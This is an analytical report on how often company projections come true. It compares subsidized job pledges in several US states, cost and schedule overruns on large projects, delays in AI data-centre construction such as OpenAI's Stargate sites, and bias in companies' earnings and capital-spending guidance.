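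Companies can create jobs even when their grants fail. The Commerce Department's 2024 figures cover 187 terminated grants, which required about 63,100 jobs. The companies created about 20,200 before the grants ended. The 50 completed grants required about 15,000 jobs, and the companies created 19,200. Across both groups, companies created about 50 percent of the required jobs, close to WRAL's figure, even though only about one grant in five succeeded. The required number is often 10 percent lower than the company's own projection, so the share of announced jobs created would be a little lower.

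The John Locke Foundation also points out that announced jobs rose by 147 percent between the programme's early and recent years, while jobs created each year rose by 31 percent. Part of this gap is due to timing, because companies typically take about four years to reach full staffing. The recent figures for jobs created cover 2019 to 2023, so it makes more sense to compare them with grants announced from 2016 to 2020. Announced jobs in that period were 57 percent higher than in the early years, which leaves a much smaller gap.

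Announced job totals have also come to depend on a few very large projects. JetZero, which wants to build a new kind of passenger jet, pledged 14,564 jobs in 2025, more than the other 23 companies that received grants that year combined.

Individual companies' results vary widely. The industrial and software company Honeywell pledged 750 jobs in 2018, and the state certified 1,050 for 2023. The IT firm Infosys pledged 2,000 jobs in 2017, and its grant ended early, in December 2024.

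### Michigan

The lowest figure comes from the Mackinac Center for Public Policy, a think tank in Michigan. *Front Page Failures* (Hohman, 2024) covers every front page of the *Detroit Free Press* from 2000 to 2020, which included 41 stories about subsidized deals to create jobs. The stories announced 123,060 jobs, and state records showed 10,889, or 9 percent. Six of the 41 stories led to all the jobs announced, and 21 led to no recorded jobs.

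The hit rate of 15 percent is somewhat worse than Virginia's. The delivered share is far below the roughly 50 percent in the other two states, partly because of how Hohman counted.

One August 2009 story accounts for a third of all the announced jobs. It said federal grants for electric vehicles and batteries would bring 40,000 jobs to Michigan, 6,800 of them within 18 months. Three other stories covered many of the same battery companies, with totals of 6,600, 16,000 and 4,000. Hohman correctly counted the 1,296 resulting jobs only once, but added up all four announcements. The pledges behind those jobs should also have been counted only once.

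Another story said a research institute would bring 10,000 jobs, mostly in Michigan and Ohio. That figure was a hope for a whole industry. The state never recorded how many of the jobs appeared, and Hohman scored it as zero.

He also scored several deals as zero because they had dropped out of the state's reports early, even though the companies had already reported jobs. The appliance maker Whirlpool announced 400 jobs in 2006 and was claiming tax credits for 552 by 2013. It then agreed to give up its older credits in exchange for a new deal, and the state stopped reporting on the original pledge. He therefore scored the deal as zero, although Whirlpool had beaten its target by 38 percent. Toyota had reported 360 of its 500 jobs before it stopped filing, and Google 224 of 1,000. Both also scored zero, although both still have operations in Michigan.

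| Way of counting | Jobs announced | Jobs recorded | Delivered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 123,060 | 10,889 | 9% |
| Without the 40,000-job story | 83,060 | 10,889 | 13% |
| Keeping only the first of the four battery stories | 63,060 | 10,889 | 17% |
| Also without the research institute | 53,060 | 10,889 | 21% |
| Also with the highest counts for Whirlpool, Toyota and Google | 53,060 | 12,025 | 23% |

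The last line is generous, since jobs that existed in 2008 or 2013 may have disappeared later. So a fair figure for these stories is probably closer to a fifth than a tenth, which is still very poor. Many of the deals date from the recession of 2007 to 2009, when politicians were keen to announce jobs and companies were struggling to create them. Editors also put the largest numbers on the front page, and by the selection argument those are the most likely to be too high.

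Even the recorded job counts may overstate what companies delivered. Hohman notes that an LG Chem battery plant met its jobs target, but federal auditors found in 2013 that many of the workers were volunteering outside the company, playing games or watching films.

In July 2026 the Mackinac Center published a follow-up on the eight largest subsidy deals under Governor Gretchen Whitmer. Michigan Public's *Michigan's largest corporate subsidies create tiny fraction of promised jobs, report says* reports that the state had offered $2.8 billion for more than 20,000 jobs, and that the companies had so far created about 600, or about 3 percent. The state's economic development agency called the study "false and misleading" and pointed out that Ford has until spring 2028 to create 1,700 jobs at a battery plant in Marshall, and that Our Next Energy has until 2029.

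The agency is right that those two pledges aren't yet due. But companies have already abandoned some of the other projects, and those can count as misses. The agency also used Ford's revised target. Ford originally announced 2,500 jobs at Marshall, so hiring 1,700 would meet only 68 percent of its original pledge.

The Mackinac Center, which Michigan Public calls libertarian-leaning, opposes this kind of subsidy. The agencies that defend the deals also signed them. Virginia's auditor has less at stake, so its results are the best starting point for estimating how often subsidized pledges are met.

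### Foxconn

Foxconn's 2017 plan to build a display factory in Wisconsin is a well-known example of a failed jobs pledge. The original contract offered up to $2.85 billion in state tax credits for 13,000 jobs and a $10 billion investment. To earn any credits for 2018, Foxconn needed at least 260 workers, but it had 178. For 2019 it needed 520, and the state counted 281. Wisconsin paid no credits under that contract.

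The 2021 contract that lowered the target to 1,454 jobs also cut the required investment by 93 percent, to $672 million, and the maximum credits to $80 million. The maximum credit per job fell from about $219,000 to $55,000. Foxconn began to qualify for payments under the new terms.

The state's caution didn't protect local governments, which had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on land, roads and water pipes for the original factory. Microsoft later bought much of the land for data centres, so the site may still prove useful, but that doesn't improve Foxconn's record.

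In November 2025 Foxconn announced a further $569 million investment and nearly 1,400 more jobs, this time making hardware for AI. If it meets both targets, it will have around 2,800 workers in Wisconsin. That is close to the 3,000 jobs it firmly promised in 2017, but they would come many years late and involve a different product.

### Chip factories

Virginia gave the memory-chip maker Micron a $70 million grant to expand its plant in Manassas. JLARC's figures imply that Micron pledged about 1,100 jobs and $3 billion of investment. It had delivered 38 percent of the jobs and 70 percent of the investment when the state cancelled the grant and took back $38 million. The jobs it created paid 64 percent more than pledged.

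Intel's Ohio project is more a case of delay. In January 2022 the company announced two factories near Columbus costing more than $20 billion, with 3,000 permanent jobs and production starting in 2025. In February 2025 it postponed the first factory's opening to 2030 or 2031. If the factory opens at the end of 2030, it will have taken about nine years from the announcement instead of four, a delay factor of about 2.3. It is too early to judge the jobs pledge, so it remains a censored case.

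The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC did much better in Arizona. In May 2020 it pledged a $12 billion factory with 1,600 jobs and production in 2024. In July 2023 it said that a shortage of skilled workers would delay production until 2025, but the factory began making chips in volume in the last quarter of 2024. By 2025 TSMC had about 3,000 employees in Arizona and had raised its planned investment there to $165 billion. The original pledge was right about the year and too low about jobs and investment, so applying the usual discount to the 2020 figures would have made them less accurate.

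Amazon Web Services also beat its pledge in Virginia, creating 1,682 jobs instead of the promised 1,500 and investing $113 million instead of about $84 million. Both companies were growing and had strong demand, which presumably helped them more than any forecasting skill.

### Apple's three pledges of 20,000 jobs

In January 2018, Apple said it would create 20,000 new US jobs within five years. In April 2021 it announced another 20,000 over the next five years, and in February 2025 it said it would hire around 20,000 people over four years. The accompanying dollar figure rose from $350 billion to $430 billion to $500 billion, and Apple raised it again to $600 billion in August 2025.

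These sums overstate how much new investment Apple was promising. Apple expected to spend $55 billion with US suppliers in 2018 at its existing pace. Over five years that comes to $275 billion, or 79 percent of the first pledge of $350 billion. Apple said the other $75 billion would come from buildings and equipment, support for US manufacturing, and tax on profits it had kept abroad. A new law required Apple to pay that tax, which came to about $38 billion. That leaves about $37 billion that could have been new investment, and Apple would surely have spent some of that anyway. The later totals also mix new projects with payments to suppliers and the cost of making television programmes.

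A company can meet such a pledge by carrying on as before, so a high hit rate for pledges like this would be very weak evidence of its ability to predict or deliver anything new. The same question arises over how much of Stargate's $500 billion is new spending.

The jobs are harder to check because Apple's annual reports give only a worldwide number of employees, which rose from about 123,000 in September 2017 to 164,000 five years later. It is quite plausible that 20,000 of the extra 41,000 were in the United States. The 2021 pledge looks more doubtful because worldwide staff grew by only about 12,000 between September 2021 and September 2025, or 19,000 counting from September 2020. To create 20,000 additional jobs in the United States in that time, Apple would have had to cut staff elsewhere.

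Apple could still claim success if it counted everyone it hired, including replacements for people who left. It had about 90,000 US employees in 2019. If 5 percent of them left each year, replacing them would take 18,000 hires in four years. The 2025 wording, "hire" rather than "create", would allow this. The three periods also overlap, so one engineer hired in 2022 could count towards two pledges.

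Specific projects within the pledges are more informative. Apple's 2021 announcement included a campus in North Carolina with 3,000 jobs. In 2024 state officials said they were working with Apple to extend the timetable by up to four years. The North Carolina Department of Commerce didn't list Apple's grant among those that had ended by December 2025, but it also didn't certify any jobs under the grant for payment that year. As part of its 2025 pledge, Apple promised to open a server factory in Houston in 2026, and the factory was already shipping servers in October 2025.

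### Jobs that would have come anyway

All of these figures are gross counts, which include any jobs that would have existed without the subsidy. JLARC cites national research by the economist Timothy Bartik, who estimated that 75 to 98 percent of subsidized projects would have gone ahead without the money. If that range applied to Virginia's 59,300 jobs, the grants would have caused between 1,200 and 14,800 of them. The completed projects received about $464 million, or roughly $7,800 per job. The cost per job that the grants caused would be between $31,000 and $390,000.

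Companies that receive grants in North Carolina have to attest that they wouldn't have chosen the state without the money, but they have an obvious reason to say so. When researchers surveyed early users of a Virginia scheme that recruits and trains workers for new plants, most said they would have gone ahead without it. The state agency that runs the scheme thinks later users would answer differently.

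Some of the new jobs also replace old ones. North Carolina usually counts only a net increase in a company's staff across the state, so a company can't count workers it moves between its own sites as new. But the count still includes workers hired away from local competitors, and it doesn't subtract jobs that competitors cut after losing customers to the subsidized company. New jobs also support others, because new employees spend money in local shops and factories buy from suppliers. States often estimate these extra jobs with economic models. North Carolina expects the 24 companies that received grants in 2025 to support about 28,200 jobs elsewhere in the economy, more than they plan to create themselves, but nobody can check that estimate by counting employees.

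Whether a subsidy worked is therefore a separate question from whether the company's projection was accurate. If a company pledges 1,000 jobs and hires 1,000 people it would have hired anyway, its projection was accurate but the subsidy created no jobs. If it hires only 400, its projection was far too high, even if the subsidy created all 400 jobs.

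## Large projects and AI data centres: cost and schedule records

State incentive audits mostly count jobs and dollars, but Bent Flyvbjerg has built a much larger collection of data on project costs and opening dates. It covers more than 16,000 projects in over 160 countries, from highways and dams to computer systems and Olympic Games. Flyvbjerg blames many overruns on strategic misrepresentation. His co-author, the journalist Dan Gardner, told Mind Tools in an interview that just under half of the projects stayed within budget. About 8.5 percent were both within budget and on time, and only 0.5 percent met both targets and delivered the promised benefits, such as the forecast number of passengers.

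These hit rates count near misses as failures. The 0.5 percent figure should also be treated with more caution than the other two, because few projects have good records of their benefits. *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021) covered 2,062 public projects but had data on both costs and benefits for only 327. In its sample, benefits averaged 94 percent of the forecast. The 0.5 percent figure implies that, of the 8.5 percent of projects that met their budget and schedule, 16 in 17 fell short on benefits, which is hard to reconcile with an average so close to the forecast.

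### How projects get into the database

Flyvbjerg and Bester included every public project of eight types for which they could find reliable documents, such as accounts and auditors' data. They think this makes their results look better than the true record, because badly run projects often don't release figures. The sample could also be skewed the other way, since a notorious failure attracts auditors and academics who document it. They also accept that selection may explain some of the bias.

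The size of an overrun also depends on which estimate is used as the baseline. Flyvbjerg and Bester use the estimate at the time of the decision to build. Critics such as Peter Love blame later changes in scope for much of the difference between that estimate and the final cost. Measuring from an earlier estimate usually makes the overrun larger, as it did for Eliasson's Swedish projects. Companies often announce a project before they have settled its design or financing, so the projections in their press releases may well be further off than Flyvbjerg's averages suggest.

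Those averages differ a lot by type of project. Flyvbjerg and Bester found mean cost overruns of 24 percent for roads, 40 percent for rail and 85 percent for dams, after inflation. Flyvbjerg and Gardner's book *How Big Things Get Done* (2023) gives 1 percent for solar farms, 73 percent for IT projects and 120 percent for nuclear power stations. They argue that solar farms stay closer to budget because they consist of thousands of identical factory-made panels, while a nuclear station is close to a one-off.

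An average can be a bad guide when overruns have a fat tail, meaning that extreme results are far more common than in a bell curve. In the book's IT data, the mean overrun was 73 percent. But 18 percent of projects overran by more than half, and their average overrun was 447 percent, which alone adds 80 percentage points to the mean (0.18 × 447). The other 82 percent must therefore have finished slightly under budget on average. Adding 73 percent to every IT budget would be too much for most projects and far too little for those in the tail.

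It isn't clear which of these classes an AI data centre belongs to. It is a building full of computers, often with its own power station, but it also repeats one design many times, like a solar farm. Cost overruns are hard to judge because companies mostly announce how much they will invest, and an overrun can look like exceeding that commitment. The head of Crusoe, which builds data centres for OpenAI, has said that they cost $19.2 billion per gigawatt including gas plants, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. An ordinary data centre building without chips costs $9 billion to $11 billion per gigawatt. The gap may come from the power plants rather than an overrun. Schedules are easier to check because anyone can buy satellite images that show how far construction has progressed.

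### Four meanings of a gigawatt

Companies describe data centre capacity in gigawatts at every stage of a project. Announced capacity may have little more behind it than a plot of land and a guess at the power supply. Contracted capacity has a customer who has signed for it. Capacity under construction is visible in satellite images as cleared land and steel frames, and operating capacity draws power and runs chips.

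Some companies call a site "operating" once it draws power, and others only once the chips are online, according to Epoch AI, which tracks the largest AI sites through satellite images, permits and company statements. When Epoch AI lacks a firm date, it assumes that a building starts up 150 days after the roof is finished, or later if the cooling or power equipment is still missing. It also estimates a building's power from its cooling equipment. These estimates could be off by a factor of two in either direction, but the error was at most a factor of 1.5 in the cases it could check.

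Some figures count only the power for the computers, known as IT power, and others include cooling and lighting. OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, has 824 megawatts of IT power, or about 1.2 gigawatts with cooling and lighting included.

### Stargate

OpenAI launched Stargate at the White House in January 2025. Its written announcement promised $500 billion over four years, with $100 billion to be deployed "immediately". It also promised "hundreds of thousands" of American jobs. President Trump put the number of jobs at over 100,000, according to S&P Global's *SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX commit to $100B for Stargate AI infrastructure* (2025). The announcement gave no figure in gigawatts, but OpenAI later described its original promise as including 10 gigawatts.

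In September, OpenAI (2025) named five more sites, which brought the planned total to nearly 7 gigawatts. It expected to secure all 10 gigawatts by December, but didn't announce that it had done so until April 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* reports that 3 of the 10 gigawatts came from contracts signed in the previous 90 days. That leaves about 7 gigawatts in late January, so OpenAI seems to have secured the full 10 up to four months after its December date, but years before the 2029 date.

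The goal had also become easier to reach. Two of the last three gigawatts came from Amazon, which was not one of the partners named in January 2025. Bloomberg says Stargate has become a catchall brand for OpenAI's data centre plans.

**Abilene.** Crusoe began building the first two of eight buildings at this first site in September 2024 and announced a year later that both were running, which Cleanview calls the fastest timeline it has measured. But Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* lists the first building as fully operational in September 2025 and the second in December. Equipment problems also took the site offline for days at a time during that first winter.

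Crusoe started the third and fourth buildings in March 2025 and planned to finish them in March 2026. They looked complete from above that month, but in late April Oracle, which owns the chips, said that 200 megawatts were operating, the capacity of only two buildings. Epoch AI estimates that the third and fourth buildings started up in late May, but Cleanview, citing a Crusoe press release, wrote that they were still offline in June. The work was planned to take 12 months and took at least 14, a delay factor of about 1.2.

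In April 2026 Epoch AI assumed that four buildings were running, which gave 0.6 gigawatts, or 6 percent of the 10-gigawatt goal. The corrected count of two buildings lowers that share to about 3 percent.

On September 10, 2026, Oracle told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI estimates that the last two were running by November 1. It extrapolated that date from how complete building 8 looked in March and from building 3, which had needed seven more months from a similar stage. But Epoch AI's timeline now has building 3 starting up in late May, which lengthens that period to eight months and moves the estimate for building 8 to late November.

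The confirmed capacity at Abilene is about 0.9 gigawatts including cooling, and the likely capacity is 1.2. That is 9 to 12 percent of 10 gigawatts, nearly halfway through Stargate's four years. These figures exclude the capacity OpenAI already uses at sites run by Amazon or CoreWeave, some of which it now counts as Stargate. A straight-line projection from 12 percent would also be unfair, because most of the other sites are due to finish in late 2028.

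Amazon began building a campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at about the same time as construction began at Abilene. According to Cleanview's satellite analysis, the campus passed 1 gigawatt in March 2026, when Abilene had about a fifth as much.

OpenAI's September 2025 plans included a "potential expansion" of 600 megawatts near Abilene. In March 2026 the company abandoned that expansion and said it would put the capacity elsewhere. Microsoft then took over an adjacent 900-megawatt site with the same builder. The expansion belongs in OpenAI's record as an abandoned plan, though "potential" makes it a weak pledge. These changes should hardly affect forecasts of US computing capacity. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has also paused a project in Britain because of high energy costs and dropped one in Norway.

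None of the other six US sites had any capacity running in April 2026, and the evidence on their first deadlines is mixed.

| Site and milestone | Projected date | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene, buildings 3 and 4 | March 2026 | running in late May, or still offline in June |
| Shackelford County, Texas, first building | late 2026 | construction due to end in February 2027 |
| Milam County, Texas, first building | 2026 | steel and roofing underway in March 2026 |
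| Lordstown, Ohio | 2026 | some land cleared by April 2026, no large data centre visible |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico, first delivery | first half of 2027 | 2029, by one estimate |

The first building at Shackelford is perhaps two or three months late. The developer, Vantage, promised to hand it over in late 2026, and a state filing now puts the end of construction in mid-February 2027. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* adds six months for installing and testing equipment, and projects that the building will start running in August 2027. Comparing August with the original handover date would make the delay look three times as long, because the August date includes those six months.

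Shackelford's gas plant didn't get its full permit until November 19, 2026, according to Thomas's *Texas Clears the Way* (2026). An earlier permit covered less than half of the campus's needs, but that would have been enough for the first few buildings, so the wait for the full permit probably didn't cause the delay.

Lordstown looks like a clearer miss. OpenAI said in September 2025 that SoftBank had broken ground there on a data centre that was "on track to be operational next year". By April, Epoch AI described the site as mainly a factory for servers and other equipment, with at most 0.3 gigawatts of data centre capacity still to come, and the town had banned future data centres. SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy indicated in a regulatory filing that the first building at Milam County would be delivered by October 2026.

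The Stargate campus in New Mexico may be severely delayed. Oracle told investors in June 2026 that it would begin delivering the campus in the first half of 2027. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts first power in 2029, based on filings for the gas pipeline that the site depends on. The state refused in March to let the pipeline cross its land. In May, federal regulators opened a full review, and the pipeline company confirmed that it had no workable alternative route. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* still projected in September that the site would reach full capacity in late 2028. SemiAnalysis's date seems safer, because the satellite images Epoch AI uses show buildings much better than they show a missing right of way. If it is right, the record includes several delays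 of a few months and one of about two years, a pattern similar to that of Flyvbjerg's IT projects.

A company that signs contracts faster than anyone can build will always look far behind, even if every building is on time. In August 2026, OpenAI signed for about 8 more gigawatts of IT power at a single campus in Pike County, Ohio (OpenAI, 2026). The first 800 megawatts are due in 2028, and construction is planned to run until 2032. The deal roughly doubled OpenAI's contracted capacity and so roughly halved the share of it that was running, although nothing at Abilene had changed.

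The terms also show how much doubt the parties have about a signed contract. Nvidia, which makes the chips, is guaranteeing the first 4.25 gigawatts. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*, cites reports that Nvidia will cover up to $105 billion of any loss in the site's value if OpenAI abandons the lease and nobody else wants the site. SB Energy presumably needs that promise because a 20-year lease doesn't make the outcome certain.

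OpenAI expects 35,000 construction jobs in Ohio but only 2,500 long-term ones, or about 300 per gigawatt. At that rate, 10 gigawatts would employ around 3,000 people permanently, so nearly all of the 100,000 jobs promised for Stargate would have to be temporary or indirect.

In early November 2026, after several candidates who favoured restricting data centres won election, OpenAI discussed lowering its expectations for 2027 capacity, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI To Press Ahead With Data-Center Expansion Despite Midterm Sweep* (2026) reported that its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the same week that the company would keep investing to meet demand. The two reports are compatible, since a company can keep investing and still fall behind schedule.

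### The dispute over 2026

In early 2026 the research firm Sightline Climate counted 777 data centres of more than 50 megawatts announced across the industry since 2024. Developers had scheduled at least 16 gigawatts, across about 140 projects, to open during 2026. Only about 5 gigawatts of that were under construction. About 11 gigawatts had only been announced, although building usually takes 12 to 18 months. Sightline Climate (2026) concluded that 30 to 50 percent of the capacity scheduled for 2026 was unlikely to open that year.

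Headlines soon misreported this forecast as half of all data centres being delayed or cancelled. Sightline had recorded only nine cancellations in its whole database, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays*. If 30 to 50 percent of the 16 gigawatts slipped, 8 to 11 gigawatts would still open, more than the record of just under 6 gigawatts that the industry added in 2025.

Sightline's forecast of 8 to 11 gigawatts by December was surprisingly optimistic given its own data, which showed only 5 gigawatts under construction. The other 3 to 6 would have had to come from projects with no visible progress, in less time than such projects normally take. Either Sightline expected unusually fast building or it undercounted the sites under construction.

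SemiAnalysis thinks the count was far too low. Knuhtsen and colleagues write that the two largest cloud companies alone were building more than 5 gigawatts for themselves. They also argue that most of the 11 gigawatts never belonged in a 2026 forecast. One developer, Energy Abundance, announced a 5-gigawatt "Data City" in Texas, with 300 megawatts due in 2026. Its website had little except a contact button, and satellite images showed no work at the site. Another developer, Cloudburst, promised 50 megawatts in 2026 as the first part of a 1.2-gigawatt campus, but some trackers counted the full campus for that year.

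Over six months, SemiAnalysis changed its own forecast of North American capacity at the end of 2026 by about 1 percent for data centres that the cloud giants build themselves, and by less than 5 percent for rented ones. That stability doesn't show that the forecast is accurate. SemiAnalysis also sells a tracker that competes with Sightline's, and advertises it at length in the article. Still, its argument about speculative projects is convincing, and it gives several examples of real projects that run late.

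The developer DataOne is building a data centre in New Jersey for the cloud company Nebius. In March 2025 it planned to have 25 megawatts running by July, 50 by September and 100 by the end of the year. The first 25 came online around October, and in December the total was still about 25, a quarter of the year-end target. DataOne had planned to deliver 50 megawatts in four months but took ten or eleven, at least 2.5 times as long. Knuhtsen and colleagues nevertheless congratulate the developer, because ten months is very fast by industry standards.

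A third estimate came from SynMax, which analyses satellite images. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* describes its finding, first published by the *Financial Times*, that about 40 percent of US projects due in 2026 were at risk of missing their dates. Major projects were likely to be more than three months late. SynMax examined actual sites, including Shackelford and Milam County, rather than just counting press releases. Construction executives also described shortages of electricians and pipe fitters.

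OpenAI replied that its build-out was "on schedule", and Oracle said that each data centre for OpenAI was "moving forward on time". Neither gave dates, which would have made the denials more useful. When they said this in the spring, the third and fourth buildings at Abilene were either just finished or slightly late, depending on whether the deadline was for construction or for running chips. For Shackelford, the later filing supports SynMax's view that 2027 was more realistic.

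In July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reported that the firm Currence expected 30 to 50 percent of the year's capacity to be late. Currence's figures, including the count of 777 sites, were the same as Sightline's from February, so the report doesn't provide a second independent estimate.

Local opposition also delays projects. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that residents blocked or delayed that quarter. SemiAnalysis replies that most such projects had no equipment on order and no grid connection, so stopping them did not reduce the capacity expected in 2026. However, it also cites New Mexico as an example of how much opposition can affect a well-funded project.

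### What had opened by late 2026

It won't be clear whether Sightline was right until someone counts the 2026 openings in 2027. Partial evidence suggests a lot of new capacity. By November 18, 2026, Epoch AI's database listed 76 large AI sites as operating and 20 as under construction, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*. That overstates how much was finished, because a site can count as operating when most of its buildings are empty, as Abilene did in the spring. Abilene went from two working buildings to at least six during the year. CoreWeave's active power more than doubled in the nine months to mid-2026.

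The property firm CBRE put data centre capacity in the main US markets at 10.9 gigawatts in the first half of 2026, with only 1.4 percent of it vacant (Vincent, 2026). Weak demand is therefore a poor explanation for the delays.

Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026) reports that companies had planned to open 110 projects in 2025, of which 26 percent ran late and another 10 percent quietly changed their dates. At most 64 percent therefore opened on schedule. The figure in Flyvbjerg's database is only 8.5 percent, but it also requires projects to stay within budget and measures their schedules from the decision to build. A data centre that had already slipped from 2024 to 2025 could count as on time in Sightline's list.

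### Late buildings and record growth

When an industry is growing quickly, a short delay leaves a large gap between planned and actual capacity, so critics can truthfully report a large shortfall while companies truthfully report record growth. Suppose companies announce plans that would double total capacity every year, and every building opens six months late. On any given date, capacity will be 71 percent of the planned figure (2 to the power of −0.5), a shortfall of 29 percent. Capacity will still double every year, and it will reach the figure planned for that date six months later.

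How much the delay matters depends on how the announcement is used. Someone forecasting whether AI labs will have several times as much computing power in 2029 as in 2025 can mostly ignore a three-month delay, but it matters to a lab that plans to train its next model in a particular building in March, and to a lender whose borrower owes interest from the day the building was supposed to open.

The stage a project has reached is probably a better guide than the announcer's confidence. Knuhtsen and colleagues start to take a project seriously once it has at least two of secured land, a definite source of power and approved permits. Only a third of the capacity that developers had disclosed was under active development in early 2026, according to figures from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie in CleanTechnica's *Good News* (2026). Builders had started on 6.3 of the 21.5 gigawatts of data centre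 capacity due in 2027.

Neither fraction measures the share delivered, because there was still time to start the rest. But both are a reason to treat an unstarted campus from an unknown developer as little more than a statement of interest. When a campus has a customer, a power supply and a steel frame already standing, its announced size has so far been a good guide, and it has usually opened a few months late. The New Mexico project had a customer and money but no pipeline, and allowing a few extra months would have been far too little.

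## Figures given to investors, and how well executives forecast

A company may never have to publish how much of an announced data centre is running, but if its shares trade on a US stock exchange, it has to publish its revenue, profit and spending every quarter. Investors therefore soon find out whether its guidance was right. If accountability makes projections more accurate, guidance should be among the most accurate that companies make. Accounting researchers have found that guidance is biased too, but that over short periods it tends to be too low.

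### Beatable targets

Companies don't have to give guidance, but many do. Almost 90 percent of management forecasts are released with the company's latest results, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Managers Bias Earnings Forecasts in Response to Current Earnings Surprises?* (2019). Stock analysts publish their own forecasts and adjust them after hearing the company's. When the next results arrive, investors compare them with the analysts' average forecast, and the share price tends to rise if the company beat it and fall if it missed.

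This gives executives a reason to persuade analysts to lower their forecasts. Suppose analysts expect a profit of $1.05 a share and the company privately expects $1.02. If the company says nothing and earns $1.02, it will miss the forecast by three cents. If it gives a range of 96 cents to $1.02 and analysts cut their forecast to the midpoint, 99 cents, the same profit will beat the forecast by three cents.

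Liu and Zhang (2019), in *A Temporal Analysis of Expectation Management*, counted the companies that would have missed the analysts' earlier target but met the lower one that followed the company's guidance. The share of such companies rose from 5.5 percent in 1995 to 20.0 percent in 2014. Some of them were honestly passing on bad news, but that wouldn't explain why guidance also became more pessimistic compared with the eventual results.

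Forecasting a range can hide some of the pessimism. Ciconte, Kirk and Tucker studied range forecasts from 1996 to 2010 and found that managers built in a pessimistic bias, which analysts barely corrected for. Investors seemed to understand the practice better, and in the later years they behaved as if managers expected results near the top of the range.

*A Reexamination of Bias in Management Earnings Forecasts* (Choi, 2000) found that short-horizon forecasts were too pessimistic and long-horizon ones too optimistic. Earlier researchers may have concluded that guidance was unbiased because they had averaged the two. Analysts' forecasts follow a similar pattern, starting high and falling until the company can beat them, which Richardson et al. (2001) called the walk-down to beatable forecasts. A high forecast for a distant year can support the share price now, and nobody can check it for a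 long time.

The study described on the CLS Blue Sky Blog found that managers released overly optimistic forecasts alongside bad results and overly pessimistic ones alongside unusually good results. Rogers and Stocken (2002), in *Credibility of Management Forecasts*, found that managers' incentives affected their forecasts when investors had trouble detecting bias. In those conditions, companies in financial distress were more optimistic than healthy ones, and companies with few competitors were more pessimistic than those with many, perhaps because high expected profits attract new rivals.

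Having to publish the result affects what executives predict, but it partly replaces one bias with another. A company whose forecasts were honest and whose errors were random would miss its guidance about half the time, so one that beats it 19 quarters out of 20 has probably learned to set easy targets.

### Capital spending in 2025 and 2026

Spending should be easier to forecast than profit, because a company decides how much to build. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, the biggest spenders on data centres, report their capital spending every quarter. For 2025, the table compares what they told investors at the start of the year with what they spent. For 2026, it compares what they told investors at the start of the year with their latest plans, as Fortune reported them that October.

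| Company | Early 2025 guidance | Spent | Early 2026 guidance | Latest 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | about $75bn | $91bn | $175–185bn | up to $205bn |
| Amazon | about $105bn | $128bn | about $200bn | about $220bn |
| Meta | $60–65bn | $72bn | $115–135bn | up to $145bn |
| Microsoft | $80bn* | $88bn* | no annual figure | about $170bn |

*Year to June 2025. The $80 billion covered only AI data centres, and the $88 billion covers all capital spending.

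Alphabet and Amazon each spent about 22 percent more than they had indicated, and Meta spent 11 percent more than the top of its range. Amazon's $105 billion is less firm than the others because the company said only that its $26.3 billion of spending in the last quarter of 2024 was a reasonable guide to the quarterly rate for 2025. Microsoft's two figures measure different things, so they don't show whether it overspent.

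The 2026 guidance also looks too low. By October, Amazon had raised its plan by 10 percent, Alphabet had raised the top of its range by 11 percent, and Meta had raised the top of its range by 7 percent. The year isn't over, so the final figures aren't known yet.

Revised guidance was much more accurate. In late October 2025, when most of the year's money had already been spent, Alphabet expected to spend $91 billion to $93 billion for the year and Meta $70 billion to $72 billion. Alphabet spent $91.4 billion and Meta $72.2 billion.

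A company can't always predict a quantity a year ahead even when it controls that quantity, because it can change its plans. These companies also had some reason to forecast low, since shareholders often dislike large spending plans. But the revisions were so big that the companies probably did change their plans when demand for AI grew faster than they expected. All of them faced the same surge in demand, so their errors are closer to one observation than to six independent ones.

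A company can also spend more than it planned without building more. If chip prices rise by 20 percent, it can spend 20 percent more on chips and get the same computers. Many data centres opened behind schedule during this period, but such delays do little to hold down spending, because companies pay for much of the land and equipment before a site opens.

### How sure finance chiefs are

Companies rarely attach a probability to their guidance, so readers can infer little from it about how confident executives are. *Managerial Miscalibration*, by Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, measures that confidence using 40 quarterly surveys that Duke University ran between June 2001 and March 2011. Most respondents were chief financial officers of mid-size and large US companies.

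Survey respondents forecast the return over the next year of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies' shares. They gave a best guess, a low figure that they thought the return had a 1-in-10 chance of falling below, and a high figure that they thought it had a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding. The low and high figures form an 80 percent range.

Across 13,346 forecasts, the return fell inside the range only 36.3 percent of the time. The range was too high in 30.5 percent of forecasts and too low in 33.2 percent. Since misses were about equally common in both directions, the main problem was overconfidence rather than optimism. The average range ran from a loss of 2.7 percent to a gain of 11.8 percent, a width of 14.5 points. It would have needed to be 42.2 points wide to cover the middle 80 percent of actual one-year returns since 1950. Only about one respondent in thirty gave a range that wide.

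In quarters when share prices were expected to swing more than usual, only 23 percent of returns fell inside the finance chiefs' ranges, compared with 59 percent in a calm stretch from 2003 to 2006. The finance chiefs widened their ranges when markets looked risky, but far too little. Ben-David and colleagues also found no significant relation between their best guesses and the returns that followed.

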